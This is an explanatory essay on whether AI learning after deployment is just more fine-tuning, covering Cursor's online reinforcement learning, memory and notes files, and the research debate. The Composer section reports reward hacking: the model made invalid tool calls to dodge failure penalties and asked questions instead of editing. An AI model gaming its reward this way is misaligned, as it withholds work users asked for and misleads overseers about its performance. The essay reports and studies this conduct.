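# Is learning after deployment just more fine-tuning?

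## What would it mean for learning after deployment to be "just more fine-tuning"?

Deployment-time learning is lasting change in an AI system caused by its use after release. Most language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do not learn this way. The developer trains the model, freezes it, tests it and releases it, so users in June talk to the same model as users in March. Some research groups and companies now build models that keep changing after release, and researchers disagree about what kind of system results. Some hold that the model simply goes through repeated rounds of fine-tuning, which the existing science of fine-tuning covers. Others hold that a model that keeps learning from its users, with no planned end, has properties that no finite series of developer-run rounds produces. The disagreement matters because much of what researchers know about neural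 networks comes from models that had stopped changing.

### From random numbers to a released model

A neural network is made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random and training adjusts them, so a snapshot of the weights captures what the model has learned, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

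A model is trained in gradient steps. In each step, the computer measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples (the loss), works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. How far the weights move depends on the step size, also called the learning rate. The main kinds of training differ in which examples they use and how the loss scores them.

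In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on pairs of a prompt and a desired answer, and usually computes that loss only on the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a person, another model or an automatic check gives each one a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. When the answers come from the same version of the model being updated, researchers call them on-policy data.

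Low-rank adapters reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. The developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For an m × n weight matrix W, the adapter is a product BA of two thin matrices, B (m × r) and A (r × n), and the model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) uses r = 16 in most of its experiments, which is small compared with the width of W. *Transformer* compares the adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. The developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it permanently by adding BA to W.

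Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, lists the usual training stages as pretraining, a "midtraining" phase that often serves as a bridge, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The developer then freezes the weights, tests the model and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stresses that the weights stay frozen after release: "When users are talking to the model, it isn't learning." Developers improve released models by collecting feedback, then training, testing and releasing a new version.

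A chatbot that remembers a user's name looks it up in stored text, and its weights don't change. If a stored document turns out to be harmful, someone can delete it, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights once ordinary training has put it there. This is why the dispute is mostly about weights.

### One equation, three conditions

Every kind of training above has the same form:

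next weights = current weights + update(current weights, data)

Each update can be written as θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + U(θₜ, Dₜ), where θₜ is the full list of weights after t updates, Dₜ is the data for the next update, and U is the training rule. For a single gradient step, U is −η∇L, where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. U can also be a longer procedure, such as training an adapter and merging it into the weights. O'Neill and colleagues did this twenty times in a row, writing a new invented fact into an open Qwen3 model each time. The later facts went into weights that the earlier ones had already changed. U depends on θₜ because the same fact may affect the model differently at the twentieth write than at the second.

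Deployment-time learning obeys this equation too. If the equation were all that mattered, the argument would be over.

A fine-tuning stage, however, runs the equation under three conditions. The number of updates is finite, the developer fixes or chooses the data, and testing follows the last update, so users only use weights that someone has tested. For example, Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes how a customer can further tune an already tuned model. The customer submits a request that specifies the starting model, the location of a training dataset and a validation dataset, the number of passes through the data, the adapter size, a learning rate multiplier and the evaluation metrics. Although the product is called "continuous" tuning and a customer can submit one job after another, each job has a known dataset and a known end.

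In deployment-time learning each of the conditions can fail.

The first condition, a finite number of updates, fails when learning is unbounded. People often confuse two senses of that word. It can mean that nobody has planned a last update, or that nothing limits how far the weights may move from θ₀, the weights that passed the test, so the distance ‖θₜ − θ₀‖ can grow without a ceiling. Neither implies the other. If each update is at most half as long as the one before, a model can keep updating forever and never get further from θ₀ than twice the length of its first step. A single fine-tuning stage with large steps ends on schedule but may leave the weights far from θ₀.

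*In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that lets a model keep learning indefinitely while its weights stay within a distance of the released ones that is set before training starts. Many released models store each weight as a 4-bit code, which stands for one of sixteen values, and any number close enough to one of those values rounds to the same code. The method writes new knowledge only within these rounding intervals, so rounding the updated weights gives back the released codes exactly. Limiting the weights this way does not keep the model's behaviour the same, since the method wrote 83–99% of a corpus of real facts into published Qwen3 and Gemma models.

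The condition on data fails when learning is user-driven, meaning that the data or the rewards come from users who are responding to the current model. Dₜ then depends on θₜ through those users. In on-policy reinforcement learning in a laboratory, Dₜ also depends on θₜ because the model trains on its own output, but the developer still picks the prompts and defines the reward. Many arrangements lie between that and full user control, such as a developer collecting conversations, filtering them and training on what is left. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) comes close to full user control. It trained a small Qwen3 model directly on conversations with a simulated user who had fixed tastes in writing style. The updated model beat its starting version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200. A busy user can have 50 conversations in an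 afternoon, so a developer who wants to review the data before training has little time.

Interleaved learning violates the remaining condition, about testing, because updates alternate with use. People rely on θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ before θ₄ exists. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that developers keep revising deployed models in successive versions. This is a slow form of interleaved learning. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) is an intermediate case. It turns each day's interactions into weight updates while the user is idle, though so far only over four days with an invented user and simulated services. Its nightly schedule leaves some hours for testing, but a system that updated after every message, the extreme case, would leave practically none.

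The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, with all these properties. Programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions, and each reaction changes its weights. These updates have no scheduled end. After six months, CodeBot's weights differ from those of the first month, and both differ from the weights that evaluators examined.

Real systems tend to have some of the properties to some degree, and you can't tell which from the label "continual learning". *Thomson* (2026) uses the label for a developer's own further training of an existing model, followed by a broad evaluation of what changed, which is a fine-tuning stage in every respect that matters to the dispute. Much of the older research under the same name is closer to this than to CodeBot. Hou and colleagues describe the classical problem as one in which a model meets tasks 1 to K in order,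 must learn each with little or no access to earlier data, and should still do well on all of them at the end. They point out the implicit assumptions that learning happens before deployment, takes place in the weights, and uses gradients on data that somebody supplied or collected beforehand.

### Who holds which view

The continuity view is that learning after deployment is a sequence of fine-tuning stages and needs no new science. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) comes closest to saying so, though Baseten sells infrastructure for running models and so has a commercial interest in the answer. It sees little practical difference between ten fine-tunes on 100,000 examples each and one on a million, and concludes, "This is engineering, not research." But it says this only of narrow tasks such as summarizing documents. It considers a model that works as an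 employee "fundamentally harder," because nobody can list an employee's tasks in advance and an employee may have to follow an instruction indefinitely after hearing it once. Lampinen also leans toward the continuity view, arguing that today's multi-stage training would not work if each stage badly damaged what the model learned in the last. But he thinks models are still poor at using earlier learning to help with later learning.

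The novelty view is that unbounded, user-driven, interleaved updating has properties that no finite sequence of developer-run stages has. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative holds this view because safety testing assumes the deployed model is the same as the tested one, though it thinks such learning is still some way off for the largest models. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has made a similar point about old safety tests. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* extends the worry to alignment research that assumes frozen weights.

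The longest treatment is Subramani and Arike's *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong. They expect two main consequences for safety. A model's goals and values could change after release, and safety measures would no longer be the last thing done to a model before people use it. They count lasting changes to notes, tools and the surrounding software as continual learning, as well as changes to weights. They think the risks are much more severe when there is no limit on how far updates can change the system and the updates are hard to read, and they treat both conditions as matters of degree. They also think it somewhat unlikely that companies will release such models to the general public.

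Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, criticize the habit of training a reinforcement learning system and then leaving it fixed. They adopt a definition by Abel and colleagues, under which a problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. They also consider the objection that periodic retraining is already a learning rule, so a system that someone retrains on a schedule is already adapting. They reply that a human usually decides when and how to retrain, and that if the system made that decision itself, retraining could count as genuine continual learning. This reply concedes a good deal to the continuity view, because it locates the difference in who triggers and steers an update rather than in the update itself.

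Expert opinion does not settle the matter. Subramani and Arike sent AI safety researchers a survey based on an early draft of their posts. Ten replied, and one of them asked that their answers not be presented. Every question was optional, so some published counts cover only six or seven people, and the organizers call the survey fairly low-effort. All the answers fell on the same side of the midpoint for only three of the 18 numerical questions, and answers to each of the three forecasting questions were spread over 70 percentage points. Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance that agents that learn continually will be widespread within three years, yet four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI systems will learn continually. Eight of nine expected such agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to make the goals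 of early transformative systems drift significantly.

In the survey, everyone who answered expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunity to corrupt a model through its training, which is relevant to user-driven data. The survey had no direct question about whether learning after deployment is a new kind of process. One respondent thought continual learning would make it harder to build deliberately flawed models for study, "especially if the 'online' part of model learning is important". The two views disagree about whether that part is important.

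### A test for individual findings

Since both sides accept the equation and allow for degrees, a verdict on deployment-time learning as a whole would not be worth much. It is more useful to take each published result about neural networks, list the premises it depends on, and ask whether any of them fails when updates are unbounded (in either sense), user-driven or interleaved. If none fails, people can apply the finding to a model that learns in use without a new experiment. If one fails, the finding may still hold, but somebody has to check. The continuity view amounts to expecting that few important premises will fail. Behdin and colleagues call for a similar audit in their own field, where standard guarantees assume that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. They want researchers to establish which results still hold without that assumption.

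A textbook result about gradient descent shows how the test works. Roughly, if the step size shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate and every batch comes from the same unchanging source, then under some technical conditions training settles at a point where the gradient is zero. Having no last update violates neither premise, because the result already assumes that training never ends. It does create a practical difficulty, since a model whose steps have shrunk to almost nothing has almost stopped learning. Behdin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of 64 weights. The weights settle on final values when the step size falls to zero, but not when the step size is itself learned and never reaches zero. Interleaving alone violates neither premise, so long as what people do between updates stays out of the training data. User-driven data violate the premise of an unchanging source,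 because the source shifts as people respond to the changing model, so the result does not apply to a system like CodeBot.

After deployment, a small enough gradient step still lowers the loss on the batch used to compute it, unless the gradient is zero. This is true of every update, regardless of who supplied the batch or who used the model between updates.

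## How do deployed systems learn from use today?

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has described two products that work much like the imaginary CodeBot. Their weights changed several times a day in response to what programmers did with their output. Most systems that learn from their users instead save text, while the model that reads the text stays frozen.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough, the editor displays a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a very large record of which suggestions people accept and reject.

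Cursor wanted to show fewer bad suggestions, because they distract people. When nobody could predict what the programmer will do next, it is best to suggest nothing. One way to do this is to hide bad suggestions with a separate filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed the Tab model itself so that it would not produce the bad suggestions.

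It did this with reinforcement learning. Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example, in which the model should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

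This is positive only when p is above 0.25. At p = 0.4, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average. At p = 0.1 it loses 0.15, so showing nothing is better. In general, with a reward of a for acceptance and a penalty of b for rejection, the break-even point is p = b/(a + b), so equal amounts would put the threshold at 50%. Cursor's real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code and making more suggestions there.

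The model never has to report p. Training uses the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to move the weights:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what the model does (show a particular suggestion or none), π_θ(a | s) is the probability of a under the current weights θ, R is the reward and J is the average reward. Suppose the model shows a certain suggestion with probability q and otherwise shows nothing. Its average reward is q(p − 0.25). If p is above 25%, this rises with q, so training makes the suggestion more common. If p is below 25%, it falls with q, so training makes the suggestion rarer.

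The average in this formula runs over the actions of the current model. Once the weights change, the old records show what the previous version did. Developers can correct for small differences by reweighting old records, but Cursor collects new ones by giving each new version to its users. Releasing a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If the loop runs around the clock, Cursor releases 12 to 16 versions a day, each handling roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

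The training method therefore requires Cursor to alternate between collecting data and training, because collecting all the data first would mean giving up on-policy data. Reinforcement learning in a laboratory also alternates between sampling from the model and updating it, as a supporter of the continuity view can fairly point out. But the laboratory can draw its samples without releasing the model, while each round of Tab's training needs thousands of people to work with a version that is about to change.

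The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the gain came from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected. The reward encouraged this, so the result is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that Tab got better at writing code. The result also doesn't show how much the speed of the loop mattered, because Cursor compared the new model with the old one, not with one trained on a fixed log of the same size.

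### Composer

Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, reads files, runs commands and edits code under a programmer's direction. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. They can imitate the computer quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor uses real programmers instead of simulated ones.

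Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from people's interactions with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor turns users' actions into rewards, which Cursor uses to calculate how to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint on a set of evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours, short enough to keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Jackson and colleagues value this because the training signal is noisy, so even on-policy training needs large batches to make progress. Data from older versions would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

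Composer therefore has a release test, but it is brief and runs four or five times a day. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time, edits by an improved Composer 1.5 were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code. Users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and it is hard to judge how reliable the first two are without margins of error or the number of users. Still, the comparison involves real people doing their own work, which is rare in experiments on learning after release.

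Cursor also found that Composer had learned to exploit mistakes in its reward, a problem that researchers call reward hacking.

One case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files and run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This could happen even without a reward for invalid calls. Penalties made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, something else had to become more likely, and invalid calls carried no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

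In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose anything for code it did not write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never scored worse than editing, and without intervention the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

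Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, and this works as intended for Tab. A programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, and any suggestion above the threshold gets a higher reward than showing none. But a Composer user who asks for an edit and gets another question loses time.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulation only raises the score, while real users trying to get things done will notice it. However, monitoring, not complaints, exposed the drop in editing. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is true but not much help, because the reward did not capture this in either of their cases. Reward hacking is already familiar from the laboratory, and the same post mentions models that split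 code into needlessly small functions to improve a complexity score. Cursor's experience also shows that the way a company collects and filters user data becomes part of what the model can exploit.

The A/B figures are for an older version. By July 2026, Pan, Baronio and colleagues were comparing a rival coding model with Composer 2.5 in *SWE-1.7* (2026), and in November Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok under "Models". The five-hour loop may also have changed since March.

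### Learning from what users write

Cursor can use clicks and edits that users keep as rewards. A chatbot mostly gets a reply, which may contain a complaint, a correction or a new topic. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* tested a way to learn from conversations in general, and also taught a small model the writing style that one simulated user preferred.

The method asks how the model would have answered if it had known what the user would write next. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's reply. The same model reads x again, this time with o added as a hint, and the computer works out how likely each token of the original answer would now be. The signal for token i is

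Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before that token. In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes and then adds a few words, and the user complains. With the complaint in view, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, so A is negative and training makes them less likely. If a word's probability fell from 0.4 to 0.1, for instance, A would be log 0.25, or about −1.4. If the user just changes the subject, the two probabilities stay close together, A is near zero and the weights barely move. Nobody has to rate anything, but the signal then depends on how well the model interprets the reply.

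The researchers tested this on 14,000 logged conversations, or about 50,000 exchanges, between real users and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They used these logs to train four other models, all open and with 4 to 8 billion weights. The largest, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five scores. It rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the quality of answers, from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a test of knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but dropped from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

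These logs came from a curated set, about 3% of a larger collection, chosen to favour conversations where users gave feedback. Training Qwen3-8B on a random sample of the same size raised its AlpacaEval score only to 50.7 and lowered its mathematics and coding score from 14.0 to 13.4. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Part of that drop is probably because older models wrote the answers. Even so, the same conversations can help or harm a model depending on how the loss uses them.

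This part of the work is a fine-tuning stage, with one round of training on a fixed log followed by a test. The experiments on personal taste are closer to deployment-time learning, because the model learned from replies to its own answers as they came in, but language models played the users. Qwen3-8B acted as both user and judge for Qwen3-4B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for Qwen3-8B. In one run, the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. In another, the user introduced three compatible preferences, one after every 500 interactions, and the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones.

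Neither part has a real person replying to a model that learns from those replies. Cursor's products do, but Cursor has published far less about what happened to them.

### Learning stored as text

A system can also learn by saving text and later putting it into the model's context, which is everything the model reads before answering. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes several common ways to do this. Memory features in ChatGPT and Claude summarize past conversations into a profile, which the model reads at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents load a file of notes about a project, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. Skill files hold instructions for particular jobs, and the agent opens them as needed. A memory bank works at a larger scale, storing many short entries and searching them for ones that fit the current task.

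Hou and colleagues treat all of these as continual learning, alongside weight updates, and sort methods by when, where and how the system changes. They object that earlier surveys concentrated on the weights. This objection is reasonable, since a user who corrects an assistant on Monday and gets the right answer on Tuesday can't tell where the system stored the correction.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much a frozen model can gain from a memory bank. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Their agent served bank customers, played by another language model, in 97 tasks that each came up four times. The agent could search about 700 policy documents throughout. After each conversation, it wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up in later conversations.

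Without the memory bank, Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded in 6.4% of conversations. With it, the rate rose to 10.3% when the model was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Each model also improved with rules the other had collected. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet's rules, and Sonnet reached 31.4% with Mistral's.

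One objection is that the agent had seen the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that each conversation unfolds differently and that the rules must describe situations in general terms, because they also helped another model. Both points are fair, but the agent's first attempts at each task went no better than without memory, even late in the order, when the memory bank already held rules from most of the other tasks. The authors suspect this is because the tasks have little in common. The experiment shows that a frozen model can learn to handle a case that comes up again, but it gives little evidence that the agent got better at banking tasks in general.

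### Text and weights compared

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two channels directly. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks across four settings: bugs in one software project, file-management jobs in a set of apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory and faulty queries to one database. Within each setting, the model worked through the tasks one after another, in five random orders. It made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them, so the score measures how much earlier tasks help with later ones.

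The system learned in text by putting records of earlier attempts and their results into the context. It learned in weights by training a low-rank adapter with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours attempts with a higher reward than the others at the same task. Average success was 28.8% with no learning, 37.0% with weight updates alone, 49.4% with the best way of choosing records for the context, and 51.6% with both.

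The last gain, 2.2 points, is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two scores, whose standard errors are 1.0 and 1.3 points. It is somewhat more credible because adding GRPO raised the average under all four ways of choosing records. A second method of updating weights, similar to the hindsight method for conversations, scored 27.1% when used alone, which was worse than no learning.

The two channels also changed the model's behaviour in different ways. With earlier attempts in its context, the model spent less time looking up things it had already found, such as how an app's commands work, but it also skipped checks that the new task needed. In the database setting, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking, and the model still avoided the needless lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that weight updates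 can teach a model how to use its notes. That seems plausible to me only if the reward is reliable, as it was here because automatic graders supplied all of the feedback and no users took part.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports less favourable results for text. It compares eight methods for teaching Qwen3-8B three unrelated subjects in turn: software tool use, financial question answering, and biology. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It updates the weights while keeping the model's answers close to those of its previous version.

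The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept records of past attempts and added new ones, all from a single setting. They never retested old tasks, so they could not have detected whether the system had got worse at them. GEPA rewrote the same set of instructions for each new subject without going back to the earlier examples, so it could easily overwrite advice that still mattered. Knowledge stored as text can still be lost if the system keeps editing the text.

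Weight updates did not always do best either. In a test on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, GEPA picked up the most new facts. The method that had done best on the three subjects got worse on facts that had stayed the same, with its score falling from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Will text be enough?

Several commentators expect deployed systems to learn mostly through text, such as notes and skill files, rather than through changes to their weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in February 2026 that companies replace their models every few months, so anyone who trains knowledge into the weights must repeat the training for each new model or stay one model behind. He expected skills and context to be "plenty good enough". That month, the policy writer Dean Ball pointed to coding agents that search a user's old projects,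 find a problem that came up before and plan around it. He saw no reason to deny that this is learning on the job. The researcher Nathan Lambert had argued in August 2025 that language models will not learn as humans do, but that better reasoning and more context will produce something that looks the same from outside. Daniel Paleka proposes the simplest method, which is to put all useful feedback in a notes file and turn any section that grows too long into a skill file.

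The experiments support much of this. Text gave the larger gain in Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison. Tablan and colleagues' rules still worked after a change of model, and Mowshowitz's argument depends on that kind of transfer. An adapter works only with the model it was trained with.

The usual reply is that some things do not fit into notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that context is limited and that a frozen model probably only recombines ideas it already has, while updating its weights could give it new ones. The essay *guardian angel* makes a similar case for personal assistants and proposes updating their weights in real time. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations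 need constant updating. That is a good argument for continuing to learn, but it does not by itself show that the learning must happen in the weights.

The study of eight methods provides a better example. Qwen3-8B read companies' annual reports, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each report contains very little information about this, so a model has to combine weak hints from many reports. GEPA produced generic advice on financial analysis, and its predictions for later years got worse. The weight-updating method that had done best on the three subjects improved from near 50% to about 62% on later years. Share prices are a noisy test, and GRPO, which also updates the weights, did badly on it. Even so, this kind of knowledge would be hard to write down.

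Companies may also train models to reduce costs. Engram, a start-up that names Notion, Microsoft and Harvey as partners, trains adapters for individual teams on their documents and their feedback to AI agents. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founder Dan Biderman says that a trained model can sometimes answer in 100 tokens where a leading model would use 100,000 searching and rereading files. Some knowledge, such as a team's priorities, may also not be in any one document. Biderman and co-founder Jessy Lin still expect to use notes and search tools. Kleiner Perkins' *engram giving enterprise ai a memory* claims that the models match or beat leading systems with as little as 1 to 10% of the tokens, but this is an investor's description, not a published experiment.

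Noeri, a company led by Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, announced $110 million in funding in November 2026. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* promises agents that learn from every task, failure and correction, and improve their skills and tools as well as their models. It gives no measurements and does not specify how much of the learning would change the models' weights.

If Mowshowitz, Ball, Lambert and Paleka are right about most products, most lasting learning after release does not change the weights. The continuity and novelty views are both about how weights change, so neither describes this kind of learning, and results about gradient steps do not apply to a file of notes. The practical worries still partly apply, since a memory bank can grow without a planned end, users supply its contents, and people rely on the system between entries. In the table, "unbounded" means only that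 nobody has planned a last update.

| System | What changes | Unbounded | User-driven | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Weights | Yes, while Cursor runs the loop | Yes, though Cursor sets the reward | Yes, every 1.5–2 hours |
| Composer | Weights | Yes, while Cursor runs the loop | Yes, though Cursor sets the reward | Yes, about every 5 hours, after a release test |
| Hindsight method, logged chats | Weights | No | Partly: real users, but replying to other models | No |
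| Hindsight method, live replies | Weights | No | Partly: simulated users | Yes |
| Engram | Adapters | Yes, by its founders' account | Partly: team documents and feedback | Yes, by its founders' account |
| Noeri | Skills, tools and models | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
| Chatbot memory, notes and skill files | Text | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

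## What is the case that it is the same process?

All the systems above that change their weights do so by ordinary training. None of them needs a new architecture, and a laboratory could use the same losses on a model it has never released.

The update rule also doesn't depend on whether the model has been released. Two copies with the same weights (and, in many training methods, the same running averages from earlier steps) end up with the same new weights when trained on the same batch, even if one serves millions of people and the other sits on a test machine.

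Suppose Cursor kept every batch that Tab trained on in March. In April an engineer could take the version from 1 March, train it on those batches in the same order on a machine with no users, and get the same weights that the live model reached, apart from small differences from rounding and random numbers. This would be a finite series of fine-tuning stages on fixed data, so fine-tuning could reach any weights that a model reaches by learning from use.

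This is the strongest form of the continuity argument, and it rules out the idea that learning during deployment produces a new kind of network. But the engineer needs the log, which exists only because people used each version as it came out. If the starting version had been different, people would have accepted and rejected different suggestions. Fine-tuning can reproduce the result afterwards, but the argument doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

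### Many stages already

Developers already train language models in the stages that Lampinen lists. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for reinforcement learning, where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. On the continuity view, a stage after release is one more item on this list. Lampinen's point that the stages would not work if each one badly damaged the last supports this view, but only for a short list of stages, which developers put in order themselves and can repeat if one goes badly.

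Baseten goes further, claiming that ten fine-tunes on 100,000 examples each differ little from one on a million. They don't differ at all if training uses each example once, in a fixed order, and carries the step size and running averages over from one run to the next, because the computer then performs the same steps with nine pauses.

Real fine-tuning differs from this in a few ways. A run often shrinks its step size towards the end, and ten runs do this ten times. If each run passes over its data more than once, a single large run returns to its earliest examples, but the tenth small run never sees the first run's data. The content of the batches probably matters most. A company that summarizes the same sort of document all year has ten similar batches, so the split hardly matters. If January's examples are all invoices and February's are all contracts, the small runs train on one kind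 at a time, while the single run can shuffle both kinds together.

Baseten recommends retraining when the data changes, which works if somebody notices the change and still has the old examples. Baseten also thinks continual learning is riskier for more general models, because any update may break something unrelated, while a model that only handles insurance claims has little else to break. It offers no measurements for this, but the argument is a reason not to extend the claim about ten fine-tunes to a general assistant.

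### The comparison with human learning

Some people doubt the continuity view because fine-tuning looks so unlike how a person learns a job. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel said he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools based on language models to help produce the show. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, and that models cannot do this. According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with him, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

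Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied to Patel on Twitter. His best guess is that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then updating, with the brain doing something like a reinforcement learning step. On this account, current AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work in a way that holds up when they optimize against that judgement, and they learn less from each experience. Greenblatt considers both gaps "more like quantitative than qualitative". He guessed that companies weren't yet running this kind of learning in normal deployments because there were easier improvements elsewhere, not because it was impossible. When a reader asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was learning more from each example, he conceded that there was no great public evidence, though companies have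 strong incentives to improve this efficiency.

Cursor's products support his guess that it was possible. They also show that the first weakness matters in practice, since Composer's reward became unreliable when the model optimized against it. Patel's later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *the next paradigm*, adds a difficulty that the two weaknesses don't fully cover. Winning an election or having a profitable day of trading requires acting in the world, the result may take months, and nobody can rerun the attempt thousands of times to find out which action worked. Mirtaheri and colleagues' model had 16 attempts at each task, while a real user may offer one. This difference in the data doesn't change the update rule, but a method that compares attempts at the same task needs more than one.

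Even if Greenblatt is right, his reply would show only that reinforcement learning can resemble human learning. It would not show that results about finite fine-tuning stages carry over to a model that keeps learning indefinitely, which the continuity view requires.

### A whole task as one gradient step

The best formal support for the continuity view comes from Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent that uses one randomly chosen piece of the data at a time. They prove that training a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its input numbers, on a whole task until the error is zero has the same effect as a single step of SGD on a modified objective.

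Task m consists of a table of inputs Xₘ and a list of right answers yₘ. The weights w solve it if Xₘw = yₘ. A large model has more weights than the task has examples, so many settings of the weights solve it, and these form a flat set such as a line or a plane. The learner starts from the weights left by the previous task and runs gradient descent on the squared error, without doing anything to protect earlier tasks.

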